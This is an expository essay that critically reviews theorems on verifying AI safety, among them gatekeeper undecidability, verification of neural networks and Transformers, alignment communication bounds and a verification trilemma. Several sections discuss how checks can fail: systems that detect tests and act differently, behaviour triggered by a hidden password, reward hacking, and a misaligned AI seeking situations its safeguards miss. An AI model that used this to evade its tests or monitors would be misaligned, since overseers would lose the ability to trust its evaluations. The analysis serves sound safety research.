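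Pérez-Acle recommends writing rules that a program can satisfy with a visible act, such as "publishes a signed statement before acting". A gatekeeper can confirm that a program follows this rule, but the statement might be false, and a program that publishes it and then opens the safe still complies. In general, if a gatekeeper can confirm that a program complies with a rule, any program that does the same things and more also complies.

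The exception is a program that has finished, since it can't do anything more on that input. The halting requirement therefore helps, because "finishes this task without opening the safe" can be confirmed even though "never opens the safe" cannot. A record of the completed runs is a certificate for a finite number of tasks, but no finite record is enough for an unlimited number.

### The safe program that each rulebook misses

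Even a short program can be hard to certify as safe. Suppose a program checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on. If it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, it opens a vault that should stay locked. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, is that no such number exists, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody can currently certify the program.

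Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct, for any sound rulebook, a safe program that the rulebook cannot certify. Let q be a program that searches for a certificate in the rulebook showing that q itself is safe, and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, q would find it and open the safe, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. A sound rulebook therefore has no certificate for q. The search never succeeds, so q never opens the safe and is therefore safe.

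If the program that checks the rulebook's certificates is n bits long, q is only a constant number of bits longer. The extra bits cover the search and the standard method for letting a program refer to its own text. A longer rulebook can approve more programs, but it will always miss a safe program of about its own length, along with infinitely many others.

However, anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound can use the argument above to prove that q is safe. They can then add q to the rulebook as a special case, but the new rulebook will miss a different program.

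The missed programs also have safe substitutes. A safe program never opens the safe, so deleting the instruction that opens it does not change what the program does. Without that instruction, q and the Goldbach program are obviously safe. The edited Goldbach program behaves exactly like the original if the conjecture is true, and the edit prevents it from opening the safe if the conjecture is false.

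The same method works for confidentiality. A gatekeeper can replace the secret with a 0 before the program sees it, which doesn't change what a compliant program publishes. No edit works as well for response. A gatekeeper can add a default answer after a time limit, but this changes what slow programs do.

The theorem doesn't cover these edits, because its gatekeeper must approve or refuse each program as written. It shows that no gatekeeper can approve every safe program, but it doesn't show that any safe behaviour is unavailable. However, while a gatekeeper can delete the single instruction that opens the safe, an email assistant can do harm with the same instruction it uses for harmless emails, and deleting that instruction would make the assistant useless.

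### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

A gatekeeper may not need to approve every safe program. Pérez-Acle lets P be the set of permitted programs and O the smaller set of programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper does its job if the set A of programs it admits satisfies

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

By his admission theorem, a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can do this if and only if there is a decidable set A between O and P. If the gatekeeper may never decide on some programs, a confirmable A is enough. The proof is short because an algorithm that decides or confirms A is itself the gatekeeper.

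For example, suppose the gatekeeper may admit only programs with two instructions, which load a number and return it. It can recognise these by reading them, and they all obey all three rules. A more practical example is the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run inside the operating system's core. It admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

No gatekeeper can succeed if O contains every safe program, while success is easy but of little use if O contains only trivial ones. For advanced AI, the important question is whether some checkable set contains only safe systems, including the ones people need. The theorem makes this question precise but doesn't settle it. Pérez-Acle also finds that the obstacle is rare among random programs and that a time limit removes it, although in the worst case checking a program then takes about as long as running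 it.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

A 2026 preprint argues that no verifier for very expressive AGI can be sound, complete and fast at once. It also claims that only narrow AI can have a lasting certificate of safety.

The paper's results on fixed systems are mostly familiar. For systems with unlimited inputs, it uses Rice's theorem and Gödel's theorem that no consistent set of axioms that an algorithm can list proves every truth of arithmetic. It then argues that finite hardware doesn't solve the problem, because by a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, no algorithm can decide, for every specification, whether it holds in finite environments of every size. But this is still a result about arbitrary specifications. It is easy to prove that a program with no instruction for opening the safe won't open it, whatever the size of its environment.

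The results on self-modifying systems use a fixed rule Φ that turns each program x into its next version, Φ(x). The main theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status, which requires three assumptions:

1. At least one safe program has an unsafe next version.
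2. The program that never outputs anything is unsafe, and so is its next version.
3. If two programs compute the same function, so do their next versions.

The second assumption is odd, because a program that does nothing obeys most safety rules. This is easy to fix by assuming instead that the program is safe and stays safe. The first assumption matters more, because it means the method of self-modification sometimes destroys safety. Suppose a system adopts a new version only if it has a valid proof that the new version is safe, and otherwise keeps the old one. If the proofs are sound, a safe version never leads to an unsafe one, so the theorem doesn't apply.

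The preprint concludes from this theorem that a system can have a lasting certificate only once its behaviour stops changing. This doesn't follow, because there may still be a proof for a particular system. For example, a system might be able to list the first t prime numbers on day t and never gain an instruction for opening the safe. Its behaviour changes every day, but one short proof shows that every version is safe.

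The preprint then classifies any system that has stopped changing as narrow, which is also wrong. A language model can discuss many subjects even though it computes the same function for as long as its developers leave its weights alone. The preprint also says that its theorem may not apply if developers restrict self-modification to a fixed set of permitted changes. It says this would sacrifice some capacity for self-improvement, but doesn't show how much.

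The preprint also argues that one AGI can't solve the problem by supervising another. An adequate supervisor would have to be as expressive as the system it supervises, so it would need a supervisor too, and so on forever. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A short program can check a proof about a system far more complicated than itself if something else supplies the proof. The preprint makes the same point when it discusses systems that must prove their actions safe and describes the verifier as fast.

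*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) asks a question closer to what a developer would want to know. A gate accepts or rejects each proposed change to a system. At step n, it has a probability δₙ of accepting a dangerous change and a probability TPRₙ of accepting a beneficial one. The paper requires that

∑ δₙ < ∞ and ∑ TPRₙ = ∞.

The first condition leaves a chance that the gate never accepts a dangerous change, and the second means the system keeps improving. A gate that rejects everything meets the first condition but not the second. If a dangerous change arrives at every step, the gate's errors are independent, and δₙ is 1/(n + 1)², the chance of never accepting a dangerous change is 50%. If δₙ is instead 1/(n + 1), the sum of the δₙ is infinite and the chance is zero. The paper proves that safe self-improvement in this sense is possible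 under some conditions and impossible under others, so the fact that a system modifies itself doesn't determine whether it can do so safely.

Developers can also repeat their checks whenever a system changes. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), the developers of one self-improving system report that its core restrictions on actions held through six further releases. Their exhaustive check covers a bounded model of the system, so the result depends on how well the model matches the actual system.

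### Running only what comes with a proof

The main reply to the undecidability argument, made by Dweomite, is that nobody has to judge arbitrary programs. People can refuse to run a powerful system unless its builders supply a proof that it is safe. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed this in 2023, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* developed the idea in 2024.

Programmers already have a version of this, called proof-carrying code. The programmer must supply a proof that the program obeys a stated rule, and the person who runs the program uses a simple checker to confirm the proof is valid. The checker never has to find a proof. In the admission theorem's terms, A is the set of programs that arrive with valid proofs.

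Undecidability still limits this approach, because some safe programs can't be proved safe. But a developer who can't prove that a program is safe can write a different one, just as an engineer who can't show that a beam is strong enough can use a thicker beam. The approach fails only if no useful system can be proved safe, and neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's implies that.

It may still be very hard to prove anything important about a large neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. It can be easier to prove something about a smaller part of the system. Suppose an AI recommends insulin doses, and a ten-line program prevents the pump from delivering more than two units an hour. A proof that the program works guarantees that limit, however complicated the AI is.

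A more serious objection is that such a proof covers only a model of the world. If the patient skips lunch, two units an hour could be too much, and the pump might have a faulty valve. The proof would still be correct, because it shows only that the program never orders more than the limit. Pérez-Acle acknowledges a similar gap in his work, where the forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm".

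A better model could include meals and valves, but it would leave out other things. These omissions become more dangerous if a powerful AI uses the model to choose its actions. Suppose that one plan in a million looks safe and unusually effective only because of an error in the model. Someone who picks a plan at random will almost never pick one of these, but an AI that searches a billion plans for the most effective one will find about a thousand of them and may well choose one. This problem would remain even if the halting problem had a solution, because analyzing the insulin program could not show whether the patient had skipped lunch.

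## What remains when machines and time are finite?

Real computers don't have the unlimited time and memory that undecidability depends on. This helps Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper, which must refuse any program that would ever open the safe. A computer with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ different configurations. If a program has run for 2ᵐ steps without opening the safe, the computer must have repeated a configuration. The computer always does the same thing from the same configuration, so it is in a loop and will never open the safe. The gatekeeper can therefore judge every program correctly by running it for 2ᵐ steps.

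This works in principle but hardly ever in practice. A hundred bits, about enough to store twelve letters, allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, configurations. A computer that went through a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. So the question becomes how long a check has to take.

### A program that contradicts its checker

If every program must finish within T steps, running it for that long settles the matter, but the gatekeeper might hope to get the answer sooner by reading the code. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster:

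1. Suppose a checker D always reports correctly whether a program opens the safe within T steps.
2. Write a program d that can refer to its own text. It starts by running D on that text, with the time limit T.
3. If D permits d, then d opens the safe. If D forbids d, then d stops without doing anything.
4. If D answers while d still has time to act, D is wrong. It has either permitted a program that opens the safe in time or forbidden one that never opens it.
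5. D is always right, so it can't answer that early. It must use up nearly all of d's time.

A slow checker D avoids the contradiction. If D takes all T steps, d runs out of time before it can act, so the safe stays closed and "permitted" is the right answer.

The exact bound depends on how efficiently d can run D. If D takes c times as long inside d as it does on its own, then D needs about T/c steps. Since c doesn't depend on T, doubling the time limit roughly doubles this minimum. The program d is short, because its length grows only with the number of digits in T. If T is 2ᵐ, checking this short program correctly takes a number of steps proportional to 2ᵐ. Memory is limited in a similar way. A checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs nearly m bits itself, since otherwise one of those programs could run the checker and do the opposite of what it predicts.

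The theorem covers only checkers that are always right. A gatekeeper that immediately forbids d is mistaken, because d then does nothing, but the mistake is harmless. Such a gatekeeper is sound but not complete, and the theorem does not limit its speed.

### How often does a short test fail?

Programs like d are unusual. To see how well a short test works on less contrived ones, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. The programs ran on a simple simulated machine with instructions such as adding one to a stored number, jumping to another line, publishing a number or opening the safe. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if the safe was still closed.

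Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and at every program length at least half of the unsafe ones opened the safe by step 6. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across the whole sample, a 64-step test missed two programs and a 128-step test missed none. These figures exclude programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could not determine. This may make the test look slightly better than it is, because a program that opens the safe very late is harder to classify than one that opens it at once.

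Running the confidentiality test for longer didn't always help. The test compared what a program published when it received each of two secrets. However long it ran beyond 64 steps, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that leaked nothing, depending on program length. At 4,096 steps, it wrongly rejected 5,434 programs. Each of them published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one output was always longer than the other when the test stopped.

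The results were very different for programs written to contradict the gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle tried eight gatekeepers with eight time limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that ran the program for the full time was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the time, one that searched its text for the instruction that opens the safe, and one that flipped a coin. Another of the seven forbade everything, and was wrong even though it never let a program open the safe.

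He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial, not typical". That is right for his random programs, but an AI system is not a random list of instructions, and presumably nobody wrote it to contradict its checker. Results about neural networks are closer to what a developer would have to check.

### Checking neural networks

Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Großmann cites this result in arguing that alignment has no general guarantees.

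This is because ReLUs can compute logical operations. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then max(0, x + y − 1) is 1 only if both are 1, and 1 − x swaps 0 and 1. These two operations are enough to turn any logical formula into a network. Some input of 0s and 1s then makes the network output 1 exactly when the formula can be true. A full proof also has to deal with inputs between 0 and 1. Deciding whether a formula can be true is the standard NP-complete problem. A solution is quick to check, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in some cases. Most computer scientists believe this is unavoidable, though nobody has proved it.

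Verification tools exploit the fact that each ReLU is either on or off. Once we know which units are on, the network is a simple linear formula that is easy to check. A network with 50 units has up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, patterns of on and off, but a tool can often rule out huge groups of them at once by calculating bounds. Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and outputs

max(0, x) + max(0, −x),

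and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit outputs at most 1, so a crude bound on the sum is 2, which isn't good enough. The tool then splits the problem. If x is positive, the second unit is off and the output is x, which is at most 1. Otherwise the first unit is off and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. These two cases prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

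An annual competition compares such tools. A typical problem is to prove that no small change to a picture of a handwritten digit makes a network misread it, or to find a change that does. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds with splitting, ranked first among thirteen tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

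In 2026 a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a real counterexample, earned nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. One wrong answer cancelled fifteen correct ones, so giving up was better than guessing. Pérez-Acle's theorem permits a checker that gives up on some questions, and such a checker can be fast because it doesn't have to answer them all.

Rounding also causes problems on real machines. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a counterexample very close to the limit may work on one computer and not on another. Earlier competitions allowed for this by relaxing the requirements slightly. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then be marked correct for proving a property and another for finding a counterexample to it. In 2026 the organisers ran every proposed counterexample on a fixed version of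 the software. A counterexample that missed the required output by up to 0.0001 still earned points, but it no longer counted against a tool that claimed a proof. The organisers admit that this makes borderline cases reproducible but doesn't settle which answer is right.

The competition shows that people can verify useful properties of some networks even though the general problem is NP-complete. It doesn't show that anyone can verify honesty in a language model, because language models are much larger than those networks and honesty is a much vaguer property than resistance to small changes in a picture.

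### Transformers and very long texts

The theoretical result is worse for the Transformers in today's language models. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study whether a given Transformer accepts any text at all. A developer might ask this about a network that accepts a text exactly when that text would trigger some forbidden behaviour. In their simplified model, each position in the text takes information from only one other position in each layer, and the text can be any length.

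The question is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. It is therefore provably intractable, which nobody has shown for NP-complete problems. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

The proof uses Transformers that accept only texts in a strict format. One example accepts a text only if it lists the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, with a symbol after each number. The Transformer checks this by comparing each number with the one before. Four-digit numbers give 16 entries, and n-digit numbers give 2ⁿ. Bergsträßer and colleagues then place many such rows one after another and have the Transformer compare each entry with the entry in the same place in the previous row. This lets a fairly small Transformer check every step of a much longer count. The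 shortest text it accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols.

If n is 5, that is already more than 4 billion symbols. If a language model can read at most a million, nobody can give it the text that would trigger the forbidden behaviour, so in practice the behaviour never occurs. With that limit, anyone can check a proposed trigger by running the model on it, and the problem becomes more like the one for ReLU networks, though it may still be very hard.

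In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) found that a similar question is undecidable for the idealised Transformers that theorists often study. It becomes decidable if the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do, though it remains extremely hard in some cases.

Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of Transformer that can't contain such large counters and may therefore be easier to verify. This applies the narrowing test to their own theorem. They say the evidence is mixed on whether training produces such compact networks, and that Transformers are still "largely out of reach" of practical verification. The makers of α,β-CROWN list Transformers among the networks it can handle, but loading a network is much easier than proving an important property of a large one.

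### What a hard worst case leaves open

Großmann concedes that these worst-case results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is also hard in the worst case, but mathematicians have found a route through 85,900 points and proved that none is shorter. Complexity results describe how the computation needed grows as problems get bigger, so a developer can't tell from them how long one particular network will take to check. A developer can also discard a network that is too hard to check, as with any other program.

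Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that worst cases matter more for advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong goals would look for situations that its safeguards don't cover. This is a good reason to require a verifier to cover every situation, however unlikely. But the complexity results are about the hardest networks to verify, and seeking out strange situations doesn't make a system one of them. A successor that an AI designed to be hard to check might be one, but people could discard it too.

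Yao claims that verifying safety is coNP-complete. coNP-complete problems are the counterpart of NP-complete ones, except that "no" answers are quick to check instead of "yes" answers. Here, a single unsafe input proves that a system is unsafe. The proof starts with a logical formula that has m true-or-false variables. It builds a system that takes values for these variables as its input and acts safely exactly when they make the formula true. The system is therefore perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs, as "it is raining or it is not raining" is. Deciding whether a formula has this property is a standard coNP-complete problem.

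The proof is sound, but Yao also says that the difficulty remains when some errors are acceptable. A system that is not perfectly safe fails on at least one of the 2ᵐ inputs, so its error rate is at least 2⁻ᵐ. The proof covers only error tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, which don't allow even one unsafe input.

According to Yao, high-stakes systems need an error rate of at most one in a billion, and this rate falls in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. The proof implies the opposite, because its threshold, 2⁻ᵐ, shrinks as m grows. Once m reaches 30, a tolerance of one in a billion is too large for the proof to apply. The proof does apply when m is 29 or less, but then there are at most 537 million inputs, and a computer can try them all.

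With a tolerance above 2⁻ᵐ, random testing becomes possible. A system that fails on more than one input in a billion has at most about a 1% chance of passing 4.6 billion random tests, while a perfectly safe system always passes. Testing can't settle borderline cases, and the test inputs must resemble those the system will receive in use. Yao also calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second, with an error rate of one in a billion, would fail about once every 11.6 days. If a single failure would be catastrophic, random testing at this tolerance is not enough.

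### Do safe systems take up any space?

Yao also claims that robustly safe networks are too rare to find, because they have measure zero in the space of all possible parameter settings of a ReLU network. A set has measure zero if it takes up no volume, just as a line takes up no area in a square. A point chosen uniformly at random from the square has zero probability of landing on the line.

The proof defines a safety margin, and a network is robustly safe if its margin is at least ε. The next step is the claim that an arbitrarily small change to any such network can push the margin below ε. This may be true if the margin is exactly ε, but not if it is larger. By the proof's own account, the margin changes continuously with the parameters, so a margin that starts above ε stays above it when the change is small enough.

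Suppose a water heater has a dial from 0 to 100°C, and water above 45°C is dangerous. A robustly safe setting must be at least 5°C below that limit. Any turn up from 40°C breaks this requirement, but a slight turn up from 30°C does not. The robustly safe settings run from 0 to 40°C, which is 40% of the dial.

Yao's own experiment supports the same conclusion. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple systems, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 0.01. Yao takes this small share as support for the theorem, but if such systems had measure zero, random sampling would have had no chance of finding even one.

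The claim can be true if safety means one exact behaviour, but then it is also true of other exact behaviours. Suppose a network has a single weight w and outputs w times its input. It doubles its input exactly only if w = 2, and a single point on a line has measure zero. The same is true of tripling the input, which requires w = 3. Measure zero doesn't make a behaviour impossible to achieve, because people can train this network to double a number.

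Allowing a small error changes this. If inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the output may be off by 0.01, any w from 1.99 to 2.01 is accurate enough, which is a thousandth of the range from −10 to 10.

Training also doesn't choose weights at random. If each step halves the distance between w and 2, a weight that starts at 10 is close enough after ten steps. Ten steps would be enough for a million such weights trained together, although the chance of guessing them all at random would be 1 in 10^3,000,000. Yao's argument that a typical training path will miss a very thin set assumes that nothing steers the path towards it. Real training is much messier than this example and may well miss safe networks, but their small volume doesn't show that it has to.

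Yao also argues that safe systems are rare by counting behaviours instead of measuring volume. Four yes-or-no inputs give 16 possible situations, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to answer yes or no in each. If only one of these ways is safe, safe systems are very rare. But the one safe system in Yao's example gives the same answer in every situation. If safety only forbids answering yes in one particular situation, half of all systems are safe.

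### The cost of agreeing on what to do

Even if people could verify a system, they would still have to tell it what they want. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a kind of agreement and asks how much communication it takes. The model has four parameters:

- M is the number of objectives, such as honesty or privacy.
- N is the number of agents, including both people and AI systems.
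- ε is how far apart two agents' estimates may be. An estimate is the score, between 0 and 1, that an agent expects on an objective.
- δ is the acceptable chance of failure.

The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages. They agree if, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two estimates differ by at most ε with a probability greater than 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of communication needs at least on the order of

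M N² log(1/ε)

bits.

Suppose five agents must agree on ten objectives to within 0.01. The formula gives 10 × 25 × log₂(100), or about 1,660. The theorem holds only up to a constant factor that Nayebi doesn't state, so this isn't the actual number of bits. In the formula, doubling the number of objectives doubles the result, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles it.

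The agents in this model are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, receive every message intact and face no adversary. These idealisations make agreement easier, so the worst-case lower bound for these agents also applies to real ones.

But the bound is not very high. If the constant were 1, agreement among eight billion people on one objective would take about 6.6 gigabytes per person, roughly the size of a film or two. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but this depends on the number of values being exponentially large. If people have a million separate values, the bound is a million times higher than for one value, which is large but not exponential.

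It is also doubtful whether alignment requires this kind of agreement. A taxi driver can take a passenger to the right address without sharing her view of how pleasant the journey will be. An AI could likewise serve two people well while they disagree. Agreement also doesn't guarantee alignment, since everyone might agree on a mistaken estimate.

Nayebi proves a higher bound for a particular class of methods, in which each bit changes the agents' beliefs only gradually and they first reconcile their starting beliefs in a specified way. Let D be the number of possible states of the world for each objective, and let ν measure how far apart the starting beliefs are. These methods need at least on the order of

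M N² (Dν + log(1/ε))

bits. This can be enormous, because a hundred yes-or-no facts about the world give 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. It doesn't apply to methods outside the class.

Nayebi also shows that agreement is always possible, by giving an algorithm for it. The agents take turns announcing their estimates, and each announcement helps the others rule out states of the world. They continue until their beliefs are compatible with a shared starting point, adopt it, and then exchange estimates until they agree. The number of messages is at most on the order of

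M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term nearly matches the higher lower bound, so there isn't much room for improvement within that class. The result also holds if agents only announce whether their estimates are high, medium or low.

Agents with limited computing power have to estimate each other's beliefs by sampling, and the guarantees become much worse. In Nayebi's example, two agents need to agree on a single objective to within 0.5, with a 0.5 chance of failure, while behaving almost like ideal reasoners. The upper bound on the number of calculations has about 19 trillion digits, but it applies to one algorithm and doesn't rule out a faster one.

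Nayebi proves a lower bound for methods that rely on this kind of sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ only about a very rare event, they may need a huge number of samples to notice the difference. An event with a one-in-a-million chance turns up about once in a million samples. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted, is "globally inevitable". The theorem shows that sampling can miss a rare and dangerous state, which a system could then exploit, but it doesn't show that every system will.

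Nayebi advises concentrating oversight on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous, and agreeing on a short list of objectives instead of trying to encode every value. Both suggestions make sense even if reward hacking is avoidable.

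## Can behaviour establish what a system or a person values?

The agents in Nayebi's model announce their own estimates, so nobody has to infer them. People who test an AI system usually have to infer its aims from its behaviour, and there are several purported proofs that they can't. Each proof uses two hypotheses that predict exactly the same observations but disagree on the question that matters, so the observations can't answer it.

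Suppose a landlord tests a heating system from Monday to Saturday, and it works every time. It might work every day, or it might work every day except Sunday. Call these hypotheses h₁ and h₂, and let d be the test results. Both hypotheses give d the same probability, so by Bayes' rule

P(h₁ | d) / P(h₂ | d) = P(h₁) / P(h₂).

The tests do not change the odds between the two hypotheses, but the landlord may have good reason to expect heat on Sunday. The second hypothesis is impossible if the system has no clock, and even if it has one, Sunday faults may be so rare that he can ignore them. He can also open the case and look. A theorem of this kind therefore depends on its assumptions about which hypotheses are possible, how likely each one is and what else people can observe.

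### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, treats an AI system as a function f_θ with parameters θ. An alignment score A*(θ) between 0 and 1 measures how well the system behaves, and the system is aligned if its score is at least 1 − δ, where δ is the slack. A good verifier should be sound, complete and tractable. A verifier is tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of θ.

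The first theorem, the "semantic barrier", is that a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable. It relies on Rice's theorem and the hardness of verifying neural networks. The second, the "statistical barrier", is that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete. Agarwal combines them into a trilemma, in which a verifier can have any two of the three properties but not all of them:

| Properties | Example | What is missing |
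|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | An exact solver for small networks | It can take exponential time |
| Sound and tractable | A tool that proves bounds over a limited range of inputs | It certifies nothing outside that range |
| Complete and tractable | A verifier that always answers "aligned" | It approves misaligned systems |

The theorems "if sound and complete, then not tractable" and "if sound and tractable, then not complete" both state the trilemma that no verifier is sound, complete and tractable. The second theorem therefore adds something only if its proof gives a separate reason why the trilemma holds.

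Agarwal illustrates that reason with a system that has one parameter, θ. The system receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. Its score is the share of inputs on which it outputs 1, which is 1 − θ. The required score is 0.95, so the system is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 scores 0.96 and passes, while one with θ = 0.06 scores 0.94 and fails.

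These two systems differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tests the inputs 0.15, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.85 gets a 1 from both systems, so it has to give them the same verdict. If it approves both, it is unsound, and if it rejects both, it is incomplete.

Assumption 2 extends this to other classes. Under this assumption, for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems that give the same outputs on all of them but have different alignment scores. A tractable verifier has time for only finitely many queries, so Agarwal concludes that it will always fail to distinguish some such pair.

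### Reading the threshold

Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, but the proof uses a weaker verifier that can only query the system. A verifier that can read θ can compare it with 0.05, approving 0.04 and rejecting 0.06. It is sound, complete and fast for every threshold in the class, even though Assumption 2 holds there.

The second theorem also assumes a much richer class of networks, so this example refutes the proof but not necessarily the theorem. The example also refutes Agarwal's remark that the statistical barrier would remain if the model class were far simpler. In the richer class, a verifier that reads the weights may well fail, but it would fail because the networks are hard to analyse, which is the first barrier.

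Even query access is nearly enough to verify alignment in the example. A verifier can try the input 0.05 and approve the system if the output is 1, which happens only if θ is below 0.05. This verifier is sound, and the only aligned system it rejects is the one with θ exactly 0.05. If thresholds have at most six decimal places, trying 0.050001 instead makes the verifier accept that system as well.

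Agarwal also derives a minimum number of mistakes. Any n queries leave a gap of width at least 1/(n + 1) between 0 and 1. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that gap, a sound verifier must reject all the aligned thresholds in the lower half. With nine queries at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 and a boundary at 0.05, it rejects every aligned threshold above zero. But the proof sets the boundary after the queries are fixed, so the result applies to a tester who must finish testing before learning what counts as aligned.

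Agarwal claims that the two barriers are independent, so that removing one would leave the other. To show this, Agarwal supposes that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The first barrier would then disappear for ordinary networks. Agarwal next assumes a sound, complete and tractable verifier, and concludes that it isn't complete. This conclusion contradicts the assumption, so the argument doesn't establish that the second barrier remains. If the verifier can read the weights, P = NP would remove both barriers for the properties covered by the first theorem's result on ordinary networks. If it can only query the network, the second barrier does remain. The barriers are therefore separate only in that they obstruct two different kinds of verifier.

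For a verifier with only query access, Assumption 2 already contains almost everything the theorem claims. The proof still has to show that different scores lead to different verdicts, but it skips this step. Systems that score 0.96 and 0.97 have different scores, but both are aligned. To repair the proof, Agarwal would have to assume that one system in each pair is aligned and the other isn't, which would leave hardly anything to prove.

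The repaired assumption is still plausible for capable systems. Agarwal defends the original by arguing that if finite tests could settle alignment, alignment would mean no more than passing those tests. A language model could behave well unless its prompt contains a particular password of 20 lower-case letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such passwords, and trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 600 billion years. Testers who can't look inside the model therefore can't rule out such a password by trying every one.

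Agarwal's experiment used a small network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs that was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. A tool that calculates bounds from the network's weights proved this for up to 49% of the square, but its attempts at 64% and above were inconclusive. Agarwal presents this as the gap that the second theorem guarantees. However, the theorem's proof doesn't apply to this tool, because the tool doesn't use queries. The network was also only 95% accurate in testing, so it may not have had the property at all. An exact check would have been easy, because 32 ReLUs divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each of them.

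Most current methods, such as training on human ratings, are neither sound nor complete as tests of alignment. Agarwal classifies them as complete and tractable because they approve every system that scores well on the ratings. But a complete verifier must approve every aligned system, including one that scores badly because its honest answers annoy the raters.

### Systems that recognise a test

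A password is one thing that could switch a system's behaviour, and a sign that someone is testing the system is another. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, describes a system by its policy π_θ(a | h, z). This is the probability that it takes action a after the conversation h, when it also observes a signal z. The signal can be anything correlated with testing, such as the format of the prompt. Here θ is a hypothesis about what the system is aligned with, which determines how it behaves everywhere. The main theorem has three conditions:

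1. Testers observe behaviour in only a finite set of conversations.
2. The class includes systems whose behaviour can depend on z.
3. Two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every tested conversation but different behaviour elsewhere.

No test limited to those conversations can therefore tell the two hypotheses apart. To find the probability of a test record, we multiply the tester's probabilities of asking each question by the system's probabilities of giving each answer, then average the product over the possible signals. Everything in this calculation is the same under both hypotheses, so every record is equally likely under both.

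The third condition is nearly the same as the conclusion, and the proof doesn't require the second. For example, a calculator that can't recognise anything might add correctly up to 1,000 and incorrectly above that, and tests with small numbers would miss the fault. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem conditional rather than universal, and accepts that tests might identify a very restricted system, such as one with no memory.

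The definition of verification is also stricter than a tester needs. A hypothesis is verifiable only if no other hypothesis predicts the same test results. Two harmless systems that differ only in how they would spell "colour" in some untested letter are therefore both unverifiable. To establish alignment, a tester only has to show that every hypothesis that fits the results is an aligned one. The theorem is a problem for that tester only if one of the two hypotheses in the third condition is aligned and the other is not.

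Recognising tests matters for a different reason. Testers can usually reduce the risk from untested situations by drawing their questions at random from real use, but this doesn't work if the system can tell which questions are tests. Santos-Grueiro gives a bound on how much this can matter. Let R record whether an interaction is a test or real use, with equal chances, and let Z be everything the system observes. Then

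V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R)),

where I(Z; R) is the mutual information between the two, and V is the largest difference between the probability of any kind of action in tests and its probability in real use. If Z reveals nothing about R, V is zero, and harmful actions are as common in tests as in real use. If Z reveals 0.005 bits, V is at most 0.1. If it reveals a whole bit, the system always knows when it is being tested, and the bound is greater than 1, so it excludes nothing.

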